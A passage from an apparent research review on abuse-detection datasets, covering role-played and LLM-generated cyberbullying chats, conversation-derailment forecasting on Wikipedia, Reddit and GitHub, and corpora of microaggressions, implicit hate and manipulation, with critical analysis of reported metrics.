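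This corpus has 19 conversations and 3,260 messages, of which 37% contain verbal abuse. One annotator labelled everything and a second labelled four of the conversations. Their agreement was unusually high for abuse data, with kappas of 0.98 for hate speech, 0.92 for the type of verbal abuse and 0.96 for humour. The rule for humour was partly mechanical, since a message counted as humorous if it contained something like "lol" or a laughing emoji. The French corpus has since grown to 36 conversations, which *Addressing Antisocial Behavior in Multi-Party Dialogs Through Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) uses to test classifiers that combine a chat's wording with a graph of its interactions.

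### What role labels add

In an invented exchange based on the ballet scenario, the bully tells the boy that he is pathetic and that nobody will come to his show. A friend of the bully posts a laughing emoji. The boy answers that the bully is the pathetic one.

A message-level classifier would give the two messages containing "pathetic" similar scores and would not flag the emoji. Role labels mark the first insult as an attack, the second as a defence, and the emoji as support for the attacker. A moderator who relied on the scores would probably warn the bully and the victim, while one who knew the roles would warn the bully and the person who sent the emoji, and protect the victim.

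In the French chats, the corpus records a target of abuse for 1,138 messages. Of these, 600 attack the victim, but 359 (32%) attack the bullies, their assistants or both. A system that flagged every abusive message would therefore often flag people who were retaliating.

A harmful-or-harmless label does not solve this, even when annotators have read the whole chat. *Synthetic vs. Gold*, by Kazemi and colleagues, uses labels that also mark the victim's own insults as harmful. The Van Hee scheme has a category for defence, but the later *SynBullying* omits that category because it categorises only harmful messages. The sender's role is then the only label that distinguishes the boy's reply from the insult that provoked it.

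These role labels are very reliable because the researchers assigned the roles before the chats began. Ollagnier and colleagues did not measure annotator agreement on them. In a real class chat, a moderator has to infer the roles from the messages, and people may change sides or be bullies in one quarrel and victims in the next. A classifier trained on the role-played chats learns roles only from conversations in which each participant has exactly one.

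### SynBullying

Ten conversations are too few to train most classifiers, and collecting more takes months of work and the cooperation of schools and parents. For *SynBullying*, Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues had three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, xAI's Grok-2 and Meta's Llama 3.3) write chats based on the four Italian scenarios. Each chat has eleven fictional teenagers: one victim, two bullies, and four supporters on each side.

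GPT-4o then read each whole conversation and labelled every message as harmful or harmless, adding the type of abuse where relevant. The researchers compared its labels with human ones on the role-played chats and found a kappa of 0.63. GPT-4o flagged 83% of the messages that people had labelled harmful, but 31% of all the messages it flagged were harmless according to the human labels. It did well on insults about relatives (an F1 of 71%) and very badly on defamation (11%).

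| | Role-played chats | GPT-4o | Grok-2 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Messages | 2,192 | 4,770 | 3,960 | 3,300 |
| Harmful, according to GPT-4o | 36% | 35% | 54% | 39% |
| Toxic, according to a message-level classifier | 19% | 2% | 40% | 15% |

The harmful share of the role-played chats is 30% by human annotators' labels and 36% by GPT-4o's, but using GPT-4o's labels in every column at least keeps the comparison consistent.

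The strangest results are in the GPT-4o column, where GPT-4o labelled more than a third of its own messages harmful but the toxicity classifier flagged only one in fifty. GPT-4o may have written bullying that contains no offensive words, which such classifiers miss. Its labels were checked against human labels only on the role-played chats, so it may also have been too quick to call its own mild messages harmful.

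### Training a classifier on synthetic chats

*Synthetic vs. Gold* tested whether artificial data can replace real data for training. A BERT classifier trained on role-played messages was right 81.5% of the time, and one trained on synthetic messages was right 75.8% of the time. Kazemi and colleagues describe these results as close, but a program that labels every message harmless would be right 69.7% of the time. Synthetic data improved on that baseline by 6.1 points, about half the 11.8-point improvement from role-played data. Macro F1 was 77.0 with role-played data and 67.0 with synthetic data.

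Training on role-played messages labelled by a language model gave 79.1% accuracy. Replacing the pupils' writing therefore reduced accuracy more than replacing the human labels did, even though the language model labelled each message in isolation.

The *SynBullying* experiments were less encouraging. Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues trained BERT on different combinations of chats and tested it on the role-played ones. When the training data also included role-played chats, they held out one conversation at a time for testing. The last two rows below are simple rules, added for comparison.

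| Training data | F1 on harmful messages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Role-played chats | 68.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o chats | 49.0% | 53.7% |
| Grok-2 chats | 50.5% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.3 chats | 53.4% | 71.9% |
| Role-played and GPT-4o | 65.8% | 78.1% |
| Role-played and Grok-2 | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| Role-played and Llama 3.3 | 68.7% | 81.2% |
| None, flag everything | 46.5% | 30.3% |
| None, flag nothing | 0% | 69.7% |

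A classifier trained only on GPT-4o's chats has a barely better F1 score than flagging everything. Adding Llama's chats to the role-played ones raises F1 by half a point, which could easily be chance with ten test conversations. Adding the other models' chats makes the results worse. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that synthetic chats can't replace human-annotated ones but are useful as a supplement. The first conclusion is well supported, but this table gives little reason to believe the second.

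They also trained BERT on the role-played chats and tested it on the synthetic ones. Its F1 score was 75.7% on Grok's chats, 61.7% on Llama's and 37.9% on GPT-4o's. More than half of the messages in Grok's chats are harmful, so flagging every message there would score about 70%. Flagging every message in GPT-4o's chats would score about 51%, much better than the trained classifier. The researchers see this as a blind spot in classifiers trained on human chats. They may be right, but doubtful labels would produce the same result.

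All these experiments gave BERT one message at a time, so they could not use the whole conversations or the roles in *SynBullying*. It is still an open question whether synthetic conversations can teach a classifier to follow a conversation.

### Do the synthetic chats behave like the role-played ones?

A classifier that used the whole conversation would depend on the social patterns in its training data. In *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?*, Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2026) compared these patterns in the *SynBullying* chats with those in the role-played chats, which they call "authentic".

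Many of their comparisons use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two sets of shares are:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m), with m = (p + q)/2

Here p and q are the shares that one category, such as the victim's messages, has in the two datasets. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and about 0.69 if the datasets have no category in common. It ignores totals, so it would still be 0 if a model doubled the toxicity of every role.

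For turn-taking, the researchers calculated each role's share of the messages.

| Role | Role-played | GPT-4o | Grok-2 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 16% | 15% | 14% | 20% |
| Victim's supporters | 29% | 43% | 32% | 31% |
| Bullies | 29% | 18% | 28% | 26% |
| Bullies' supporters | 26% | 24% | 26% | 23% |

Grok came closest, with a divergence of 0.001, followed by Llama with 0.002. GPT-4o had a divergence of 0.014 because it gave many of the bullies' turns to the victim's supporters.

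For power, a GPT model labelled what each message did, and the researchers calculated the share of a role's messages that were commands or accusations:

P(power | role) = (commands + accusations) / all messages by that role

In the role-played chats, the figure was 9.1% for bullies and 4.8% for victims. It was also higher for bullies in all three models' chats, but GPT-4o and Grok widened the gap and Llama narrowed it.

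This is weaker evidence of a preserved power imbalance than it seems, because people can give commands or make accusations without dominating anyone. "Leave him alone" is a command, for example, and "you started it" is an accusation. In the role-played chats, the victim's supporters used the most commands and accusations, at a rate of 19.8%, more than twice the rate for bullies. In GPT-4o's imitations, the bullies' supporters had the highest rate instead, while in Grok's the two groups of supporters had nearly equal rates.

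The models were much worse at reproducing how people defend themselves and joke.

| | Role-played | GPT-4o | Grok-2 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology or defence, victim's supporters | 25% | 71% | 99% | 81% |
| Jokes, bullies | 13.3% | 10.7% | 3.1% | 5.6% |
| Jokes, victim's supporters | 5.4% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |

In the role-played chats, victims wrote apologies and defences about twice as often as their supporters did (50% against 25%). In Grok's and Llama's chats, supporters wrote them more often than victims. Pupils playing the supporters also made jokes, which the supporters in the models' chats almost never did. The generated supporters always side with the victim, so the two sides are easier to tell apart than they were even among pupils with assigned roles.

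The artificial victims are also more passive. In the role-played chats, "I" and similar words made up 7.6% of the victims' words, and "you" and similar words made up 5.7%. For Grok's victims, the figures were 13.0% and 1.5%, and the other two models' victims differed in the same direction. The artificial victims talk about themselves and rarely address anyone, so their chats probably contain fewer examples of a victim retaliating.

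### The amount of abuse and its timing

Mean toxicity in the role-played chats, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.27 for bullies, 0.24 for their supporters, 0.18 for the victim's supporters and 0.06 for victims. Grok, GPT-4o and Llama all made the bullies' side more toxic than the victim, and their divergences from the role-played chats were small, between 0.012 and 0.016. Grok had the smallest divergence, but its toxicity levels were the furthest from those in the role-played chats, and much too high. GPT-4o was far too mild in every role. Llama's levels were the closest, but it understated the toxicity of the bullies' supporters.

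Swearing followed a similar pattern. According to the paper, bullies' profanity rates were 8.7 in the role-played chats, 37.6 in Grok's and 8.9 in Llama's, while GPT-4o's chats had very little. The paper describes these as rates per 100 words, but *SynBullying* reports 0.78 per 100 for the same role-played chats overall. The higher figures are probably percentages of messages containing a swear word. Kazemi and colleagues call GPT-4o the closest match on profanity, although Grok is closer by their own divergence figures (0.007 against 0.028).

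The kinds of abuse changed too. General insults were still the most common in every set of chats, but Grok and Llama produced too many sexist insults and insults about relatives. Grok also added racist insults, which the role-played chats did not contain. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review, warns that synthetic abuse data can reproduce or amplify a model's existing biases. A classifier trained on Grok's chats could learn that bullying is mostly crude and often sexist, and become worse at detecting other kinds.

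To measure escalation, the researchers divided each conversation into 20 equal parts and averaged the toxicity of the messages in each part across all the chats. The role-played chats did not escalate steadily. Their mean toxicity was between 0.23 and 0.26 early on, returned to 0.26 around the middle, and fell to about 0.13 at the end.

Llama followed this curve most closely, with a typical gap of about 0.05 at each point, compared with 0.17 for GPT-4o and 0.20 for Grok. GPT-4o matched the original's rises and falls slightly better than Llama did, with a correlation of 0.55 against 0.49. Grok's correlation was −0.33, which Kazemi and colleagues interpret as toxicity moving in the opposite direction. With only 20 points, though, the 95% confidence interval for Grok runs from roughly −0.67 to 0.13, which includes zero, and the difference between GPT-4o and Llama is too small to distinguish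 from chance. The original curve is also an average of ten conversations of very different lengths, so one or two long quarrels may have produced its middle peak.

Three researchers, one a social scientist and two computer scientists, then read 99 snippets of 20 messages without knowing which were synthetic. By majority vote, they found cyberbullying in every snippet from the role-played chats, Grok and Llama, but in only 16 of the 24 from GPT-4o. This supports the suspicion that GPT-4o had labelled some of its own harmless messages as harmful. The researchers attribute GPT-4o's milder messages to its safety training, which is plausible, but they did not test this.

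Llama's snippets scored 4.36 out of 5 for realism and the role-played ones 4.38. Grok's snippets scored higher than the pupils' own chats for how believable the roles were (4.71 against 4.51). Adult raters may find a bully more believable if he acts like one all the time. The raters showed almost no agreement beyond chance, with kappas between −0.03 and 0.07. Kazemi and colleagues point out that kappa is misleadingly low when nearly all ratings are 4 or 5, and a measure that corrects for this gave 0.79 to 0.92. The raters agreed that nearly everything looked realistic, but not on which snippets looked more realistic than others.

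### Imitating a role-play

The comparison measures how closely a model's writing resembles English translations of chats in which Italian 12- and 13-year-olds pretended to bully someone. The translation alone could affect the swearing, jokes and toxicity scores.

It matters more that the pupils were pretending. They had agreed to take part and knew that researchers would read what they wrote. In the French sessions, teachers were in the room and a researcher watched the chat to enforce the rules. Nobody had to face a bully at school the next day over what they wrote as the victim. The players were schoolmates, so real relationships may still have influenced the chats, but the researchers tried to limit this. In a couple of cases, teachers advised against giving a pupil a certain role because of earlier trouble in the class or the pupil's personality.

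Ollagnier and colleagues say they can't certify that their chats are realistic, but they have some confidence in them because the scenarios come from real cases, a fast group chat leaves little time to invent things, and earlier research found role-play a better guide to real language use than interviews or questionnaires. These are fair reasons to trust the wording of the chats, but they don't show that the chats capture repeated abuse. Each game lasts 45 minutes, so a remark like the one about Maya's jumper can't come back two days later. The researchers write that they could not identify cyberbullying as such because of this time frame.

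*BullyBench* criticises scripted role-play for lacking conversational realism. Its own dataset comes from 15- and 16-year-olds who worked as co-researchers. Social scientists, psychologists and content moderators judged how realistic it was. Teenagers know better than language models, and probably better than most adults, how their classmates exclude someone without swearing. But the co-researchers were still writing examples for a study, and only a comparison with real chats can show how accurate those examples are.

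## Wikipedia and Reddit conversations that end in a personal attack

Wikipedia talk pages and Reddit threads contain real quarrels, unlike role-played chats, which are staged and last less than an hour. Every comment is in order and timestamped. Researchers have used these conversations to test whether software can forecast derailment, the point at which a civil conversation turns into a personal attack. The model receives only the comments that precede the abusive message, whereas a classifier given the parent post also receives the message itself.

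### The Conversations Gone Awry corpora

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Conversations Gone Awry*, reconstructed about 50 million conversations from Wikipedia's talk pages. Because attacks are rare, they used Perspective to find conversations in which at least two harmless-looking comments (scores below 0.4) came before one that scored 0.6 or more. The attacker also had to be one of the two people who opened the conversation, which ruled out strangers who joined only to insult someone.

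Three crowd-workers then read each candidate, and the researchers kept the 14% in which all three agreed that the last comment attacked another participant. Other workers checked that the earlier comments were civil. The researchers paired each of these conversations with one from the same talk page that stayed civil. Without the pairing, a model could do well just by learning that people quarrel more about religion and politics. The corpus has 1,270 conversations, half of which end in an attack, with an average of 4.6 comments per conversation.

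Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trouble on the Horizon*, expanded the Wikipedia corpus to 4,188 conversations and built a second one from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In the Reddit corpus, a conversation counts as derailed if a moderator removed a comment for breaking the rule "Don't be rude or hostile to other users". Each derailed conversation is paired with a civil one from under the same original post. The first version of the Reddit corpus had 6,842 conversations.

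The moderators' removals reflect what a real community won't tolerate, but nobody checked that the earlier Reddit comments were civil, so some successful forecasts may be based on rudeness that is already there. Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) point out in *Wait! There's a Way Out* that the Wikipedia corpus is unlikely to contain quarrels that cooled down, because its creators did filter out conversations with rude comments before the end.

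### Warning signs in the first two comments

Zhang and colleagues found that Wikipedia conversations that ended in a personal attack were more likely to open with a direct question, a sentence starting with "you" or a dispute about a fact in the article. Conversations that stayed civil were more likely to open with a greeting, thanks, an offer to coordinate work or a hedge such as "it seems". In the first reply, "you" was more common before an attack, while sentences starting with "I" or "we" were more common in conversations that stayed civil.

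The other editor's comments also contained warning signs. When the future attacker opened the conversation, the other editor's reply contained more "you" than usual, perhaps because that editor was pushing back. These are correlations, so a blunt question may provoke hostility or just reveal hostility that already exists.

A simple model that used these signs picked the derailing conversation out of a pair 61.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Using Perspective's scores for the same two comments gave 60.5%, and combining the scores with the signs gave 64.9%. The editors' experience and anonymity were barely more useful than guessing (51.2%), though these facts don't describe any history between the two people. Human volunteers, by majority vote of three, were right on 72% of 100 pairs. The opening exchange therefore gives some indication of what will follow, but even people can't infer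 very much from it.

### How CRAFT reads a conversation

A model limited to the opening exchange can't react to anything that happens later. CRAFT, which Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil introduced with the expanded corpora, makes a new forecast after every comment. Like the hierarchical attention network for comment sections, it has one recurrent network that turns comment n into a vector, e_n, and another that updates a summary of the conversation:

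h_n = f(h_(n−1), e_n)

Here h_n is the updated summary and f is a function learned in training. A few more layers convert h_n into the probability that an attack will follow. Because h_n depends on the previous summary, a curt answer can raise the probability more after three dismissive replies than after a friendly greeting.

When the researchers trained CRAFT on only a few thousand labelled conversations, it did no better than guessing. They therefore trained it first to write the next comment in unlabelled conversations, a million from Wikipedia and more than 600,000 from Reddit, and then to forecast attacks.

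CRAFT correctly classified 66.5% of the Wikipedia conversations and 63.4% of the Reddit ones. On Wikipedia, its first correct warning came three comments before the attack on average, and at least three hours before it in more than half of cases.

Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil trained and tested CRAFT on shuffled conversations to see whether the order of comments mattered. Accuracy fell to 65% on Wikipedia and 59.5% on Reddit. The Wikipedia drop is about 13 conversations in a test set of roughly 840, so it could be due to chance. The Reddit drop is better evidence that the order contains information that the separate comments don't.

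### From forecasts to alarms

The later models differ in design but perform the same task. After comment t, the model estimates

p_t = P(attack later | comments 1 to t)

and raises an alarm if p_t is above a threshold T, which researchers choose using separate data. One alarm is final. The conversation counts as predicted to derail, even if the estimate falls again afterwards. An alarm before an attack is a hit, and any alarm in a conversation that stays civil is a false positive.

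This rule gives a model a chance to raise a false alarm at every comment. If each comment in a civil conversation independently had a 7% chance of setting off an alarm, 35% of six-comment conversations would produce at least one.

*Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models under the same rules. It extended the ChangeMyView corpus to 19,578 conversations, half of which derail. The best model, Google's 9-billion-parameter language model Gemma2, was right 71.0% of the time. It caught 76.1% of the conversations that derailed but also flagged 34.2% of the civil ones. CRAFT was right 62.8% of the time and flagged 55.5% of the civil conversations. All 13 models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so larger models may do better.

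The choice of threshold matters more than usual. For the six best models, the best value of T averaged 0.65, and using 0.5 instead lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 3.6 points. Tran and colleagues suspect this is because the models train only on the moment just before the final comment. A quarrel that flared up and then cooled down appears in training only after it has calmed, so the models overestimate the danger of tense moments.

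To warn of attacks earlier, models can be trained on unfinished conversations as well as complete ones. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021), in *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, found that this gave earlier warnings with slightly lower F1 when the data were of high quality, but badly hurt performance when the data were noisy.

### The recovery measure

Accuracy ignores everything that happens after the first alarm. Suppose T is 0.65 and a model's estimates over four comments are 0.3, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. The model raised an alarm after the second comment, but by the end its estimate was back below the threshold. Tran and colleagues call this a recovery. It is correct if the conversation stays civil and incorrect if it ends in an attack. Their measure is

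recovery = (correct recoveries − incorrect recoveries) / all conversations

They also prove that this equals the accuracy of the model's last forecast minus its ordinary accuracy. The last column below uses that result.

To find out how much the models used context, they gave two of them only the latest comment at each step.

| Model | Accuracy | Correct recoveries | Incorrect recoveries | Recovery | Accuracy of last forecast |
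|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 62.8% | 12.0% | 7.1% | +4.9 | 67.7% |
| DeBERTaV3 | 68.9% | 7.6% | 6.5% | +1.1 | 70.0% |
| DeBERTaV3, latest comment only | 67.9% | 13.4% | 16.9% | −3.5 | 64.4% |
| Gemma2 | 71.0% | 8.4% | 6.6% | +1.8 | 72.8% |
| Gemma2, latest comment only | 68.7% | 10.0% | 14.7% | −4.7 | 64.0% |

Removing the earlier comments lowered accuracy by only 1.0 point for DeBERTaV3 and 2.3 points for Gemma2, much as the parent post seemed to make little difference to many classifiers. But it lowered recovery by 4.6 and 6.5 points respectively, and without that context both models withdrew more correct alarms than false ones.

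The alarm rule explains the difference. Once a comment sets off an alarm, the alarm stays on for the rest of the conversation, even if the model can no longer read that comment. A model without context can therefore score well if it recognises a tense comment at any point. Accuracy mostly measures this ability, and barely measures whether the model can follow what happens next, which is the main reason to forecast comment by comment. Without the earlier comments, a model can mistake a polite comment in the middle of a quarrel for a sign of calm. The last forecasts do test whether a model can follow the conversation, and without context their accuracy fell by 5.6 points for DeBERTaV3 and 8.8 for Gemma2.

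However, a high recovery score does not necessarily mean that a model forecasts well. CRAFT had the highest recovery of the 13 models and the lowest accuracy, because it raised so many false alarms that it had more of them to correct. A perfect forecaster would score zero because it would have no false alarms to correct.

### One alarm in ten

Half of the conversations in these corpora derail, but on a real forum the share is much smaller. If it were 5%, 500 of every 10,000 conversations would derail, and Gemma2 would catch about 381 of them. It would also wrongly flag 34.2% of the other 9,500, or 3,249 conversations. About 10% of its 3,630 flags would be correct, compared with 69% in the benchmark.

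If 1% of conversations derailed, one alarm in 45 would be correct. If 5% derailed and recall stayed the same, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 34.2% to 4% for half the alarms to be correct.

The 5% is an assumption, and even if it is correct, one in ten may be too pessimistic. The civil conversations in the corpus appeared under the same posts as the derailed ones, so many of them are probably heated. A real forum also has many conversations in which nobody disagrees, and these should set off fewer alarms. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil acknowledged in 2019 that derailment is rare and that practical use would need a stricter threshold, but they left open whether the loss of recall would be acceptable.

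### Waiting to see whether tension passes

People raise far fewer false alarms than the models. Kim and colleagues turned the forecasting task into a game for nine volunteers, who revealed ChangeMyView conversations one comment at a time and had to raise the alarm before any attack appeared. In the second round, players raised false alarms in 15.6% of civil conversations, compared with 36.2% for Gemma2 on the same sample. They caught only 55.6% of the derailments, so their overall accuracy was about the same as the model's. The 15.6% is only 7 of 45 judgments, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

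Kim and colleagues think that people can tell which tense moments will pass. As evidence, they report that Gemma2's estimate of the danger fell after 61% of its own alarms but after only 24% of the players' alarms. This difference is partly an artefact, because the model raises an alarm when its own estimate is unusually high, so the next estimate will often be lower whatever anyone writes. The players' alarms didn't depend on the model's estimate, so there is less reason to expect a fall after them.

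The researchers then built a system that waits in a similar way. When the estimate passes the threshold, a language model writes ten possible next replies, and the forecaster scores the conversation with each one added. If at least eight of the ten look calm, the system waits for the real next comment. Waiting reduced false positives from 34.3% to 26.7% and recall from 76.1% to 68.4%, while accuracy stayed at 70.9%.

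A higher threshold could have achieved most of this trade-off. With a threshold chosen in hindsight to give the same false positive rate of 26.7%, the original model had a recall of 66.8%, so the imagined replies add only about 1.6 points of recall. If 5% of conversations ended in a personal attack, waiting would raise the share of alarms that are correct from about 10% to 12%, compared with 16% for the human players.

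Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, had reported a larger benefit from imagined replies. Their system wrote five continuations of each Wikipedia conversation, classified each one and took a majority vote. Its accuracy was 71.4%, compared with 64.5% for the same language model (Mistral) without the continuations. But it had the advantage of making its forecast just before the final comment, which requires knowing when the conversation will end. When the input was only the first two comments, the continuations raised one model's accuracy from 55.6% to 56.4% and lowered Mistral's from 56.0% to 54.5%. Kim and colleagues tried a similar vote in the comment-by-comment task on Reddit, and accuracy fell from 70.9% to 70.0%.

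In the same 2025 experiments, BART, an older language model, correctly predicted whether a conversation would end in a personal attack 55.6% of the time after two comments, 64.1% after four and 65.4% after all but the last. When the last comment was included, the model only had to recognise an attack, and it was right 95.5% of the time. Tension builds up in a way that a model can partly detect, but the outcome is still hard to predict one comment before the end.

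### Quarrels on GitHub

Programmers use GitHub to share code and report bugs, and their quarrels often start with a tool that doesn't work. In *Toxicity Ahead*, Imran, Zita and colleagues (2025) collected 159 GitHub threads that turned toxic after some warning and 207 that did not turn toxic. In each toxic thread, they marked the first comment where the discussion had visibly soured. The first toxic comment typically came three comments later. It came within 24 hours in 64% of threads, but took more than a week in a quarter of them.

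The souring comments often expressed bitter frustration or impatience. As on Wikipedia, they also contained more questions and more "you" than ordinary comments.

In the forecasting method, a language model first summarises how the participants are treating one another, leaving out the technical content, and then estimates the chance of toxicity from the summary alone. With Qwen 2.5, this method reached an F1 of 0.901, while CRAFT reached 0.580 at best. CRAFT is a weak baseline here, because flagging every thread would give an F1 of 0.61.

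The new method's 0.901 is also inflated. It is the best result from four thresholds tried on the same threads, and the researchers wrote the prompt using their findings about those threads. They also left out 34 of the 198 toxic threads, just over one in six, because the toxicity came without warning and there was apparently nothing to forecast from. If the method had missed all 34, its recall would have been about 71% instead of 86%.

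The system's F1 was 0.797 on 308 threads that other researchers had collected. The precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 7%, so at a base rate of 5%, nearly four in ten alarms would be correct. This is much better than one in ten, but the system made only one forecast per thread, so it had only one chance to raise a false alarm on each.

Forecasters also don't always work on a new platform. In *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026) trained models on one platform and tested them on another, averaging the scores over training sets of different sizes. Their best model had a macro F1 of 61.5% on Wikipedia after training on Reddit, close to the 62.5% it reached after training on Wikipedia. But no model trained on GitHub scored above 36.2% on Reddit, where guessing would score 50%.

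The threshold was part of the problem. The best GitHub-trained model did somewhat better than chance on Reddit when scored on a measure that doesn't use a threshold. A community that wants to use a forecaster trained elsewhere would at least need enough labelled conversations of its own to set a new threshold.

### Trials with moderators and users

Schluger, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions*, studied how Wikipedia's moderators try to prevent quarrels and how software might help them. They chose Wikipedia partly because its moderators have a lot of discretion and already use algorithmic tools. They do not claim that their findings apply to other platforms. According to Imran and colleagues' summary of the findings, moderators already use tone to judge whether a discussion may derail, and a discussion is probably over if nobody has commented for two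 or three days. A warning is therefore useful only if someone reads it soon.

*Thread With Caution* (Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2022) describes ConvoWizard, a tool that showed ChangeMyView users how likely their conversation was to derail and whether the reply they were drafting would raise or lower the tension. False positives were the users' main complaint, and according to Kim and colleagues, 62% reported them as a common issue.

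False alarms are probably a bigger burden for moderators than for participants. If one alarm in ten is right, a moderator has to read ten conversations to find one that will derail, while a participant only has to reread a draft. But a tool that keeps warning participants about ordinary disagreement may discourage them from disagreeing.

Trials of these tools need a comparison group that gets no warnings, because a warning that prevents an attack looks like a false positive.

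### Harassment that never reaches an open attack

In all these corpora, a conversation counts as a positive case only if it contains an openly hostile comment. The Wikipedia corpus depends even more directly on message-level detection, because Zhang and colleagues used Perspective to find the attacks. They acknowledge that they may have missed subtler attacks as a result.

In the invented class chat, the rudest message to Maya scored 0.28, far below the 0.6 threshold used in the Wikipedia search. If that week's chat were in the corpus, it would be labeled as a conversation that stayed civil. Flagging it would count as a false positive, and a model trained on such examples would learn not to flag them.

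Suppose that Maya loses her temper on Saturday and derails the conversation by swearing at one of the four classmates. A good forecaster might have flagged the conversation as early as Thursday, when she asked them to stop, but the corpus would still record Maya as the attacker.

Forecasting also assumes that harassment escalates. Even the role-played bullying chats did not become steadily more toxic, and a group can exclude someone for months without becoming more hostile. Each conversation in the corpora is a single thread that stops at the first attack, so the data can't show whether the same person attacks the same target again later.

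## Insinuation, exclusion and manipulation: corpora of indirect aggression

Indirect aggression, which the derailment corpora leave out, is hard to recognise in a single message because the hostility comes from something outside the words, such as a fact the reader doesn't know, a person the group has left out, or a second meaning the sender can deny. Each invented message below looks harmless until the reader learns one more fact.

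| Form | Message | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | "Best sleepover ever, thanks for coming everyone!" | The sender invited everyone in the chat except Aisha. |
| Rumour | "Ask Tom why he really changed schools" | Tom's family moved house, and the sender knows it. |
| Mock concern | "Are you eating properly? We're worried about you" | The sender makes fun of the target's weight in another chat. |
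| Denying the target's experience | "I never said that, you're imagining things" | The sender did say it, in the same chat on Monday. |

People with good intentions write messages like these all the time, and the facts that would reveal the aggression are in different places. The earlier messages in the chat would expose the denial, but probably none of the others, because the sleepover happened offline, the jokes about weight are in another chat, and nobody has written down what Tom's classmate knows. Adding conversational context, as the Reddit corpora did, therefore solves only part of the problem.

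### Where the corpora get the missing information

In *Finding Microaggressions in the Wild*, Breitfeller, Ahn and colleagues (2019) used targets' own accounts to study microaggressions, which are remarks that express prejudice subtly and often unconsciously, such as "But where are you from, originally?" They collected 2,934 accounts from a website where people describe what happened, the context and how it made them feel. Of these, 1,314 involve gender and 1,278 involve race. The researchers sorted 1,300 accounts into four themes, one of which covers denying the target's experience ("It was just a joke! You're too sensitive"). Toxicity scores are little help with such remarks. For example, Perspective gave "So you make the coffee and he does the work?" a score of 0.07 out of 1.

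Annotators can also write out what a post implies. In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) did this for implicit hate speech, which disparages a group in coded or indirect language. They started with 4.7 million tweets from the accounts of US hate groups and filtered out those with openly offensive wording. Crowd-workers labelled the remaining tweets as explicit hate, implicit hate or neither, and trained research assistants sorted the implicit ones into six categories. For each of 6,346 implicitly hateful tweets, two annotators then named the target group and wrote the implied statement. For example, an annotator spelled out "black people only seem to thrive in white countries. how strange" as "black people can't survive without white people".

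The manipulation corpora label each dialogue as a whole. For *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), students judged 4,000 film dialogues between two characters, averaging 6.5 utterances each. *MentalManip* defines manipulation as using language to influence or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. Annotators also chose from 11 techniques, such as denial and feigned innocence, and five vulnerabilities, such as low self-esteem.

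Later corpora no longer relied on film scripts. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) introduced a set of multi-person conversations from reality shows, on the grounds that films follow tropes. In *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) labelled 5,000 short dialogues from unscripted web videos and also ran tests on an existing corpus of 1,038 courtroom exchanges. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) lists further benchmarks, though its own experiments concern language models manipulating people.

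| | Reported microaggressions | Implicit hate | Film dialogues | Web-video dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Target's account of an incident | Single tweet | Two-person dialogue | Short dialogue |
| Main label | Theme | Hateful or not, category, implied meaning | Manipulative or not, technique, vulnerability | Manipulative or not |
| Agreement (kappa) | 0.46 on theme | 0.55 to 0.61 on category | 0.60 on manipulation | 0.52 on manipulation |
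| Best trained classifier in these studies | F1 of 44% | F1 of 70% | 79% accuracy | 81% accuracy |

The kappas look similar but measure agreement on different questions. Breitfeller's annotators agreed moderately on the theme of each microaggression, but they assumed that every account described one, so their kappa of 0.46 doesn't show whether strangers would have recognised the remarks as hostile. On implicit hate, all three crowd-workers agreed on only 45.6% of tweets. Their agreement on the finer categories was below 30%, so the researchers hired and trained assistants.

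### Which corpus holds the history

Only the reported microaggressions describe what the target knew at the time. That is an advantage, but the history is one person's recollection, with no transcript to check it against. Breitfeller and colleagues warn that people may misremember the wording and that they recall the most striking incidents more easily. The contributors presumably also knew the word "microaggression" before they visited the site.

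The implicit-hate corpus includes no conversation history, and its written implications record only what a reader inferred. Sometimes that inference depends on which account posted the tweet. ElSherief and colleagues give the example "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans". They explain that, coming from a hate group, it attacks Disney for supposedly hiring non-whites. From someone else, it might be an ordinary complaint about outsourcing, and a classifier that receives only the words can't distinguish the two.

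A film dialogue shows how pressure builds within a scene, but not what happened in earlier scenes. A character who insists that something never happened may be lying or may be right, and six lines are usually too few to tell which. Researchers could probably recover some of this history, because the dialogues come from complete film scripts, but Wang and colleagues gave annotators only the extract and replaced the characters' names with "Person1" and "Person2".

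None of these corpora has a label for leaving someone out of an event or spreading a rumour about an individual, the classic forms of indirect aggression in research on schoolchildren. Even a perfect score on all of them would therefore be little evidence that a system could detect cases like Aisha's or Tom's.

### Language models on manipulative dialogue

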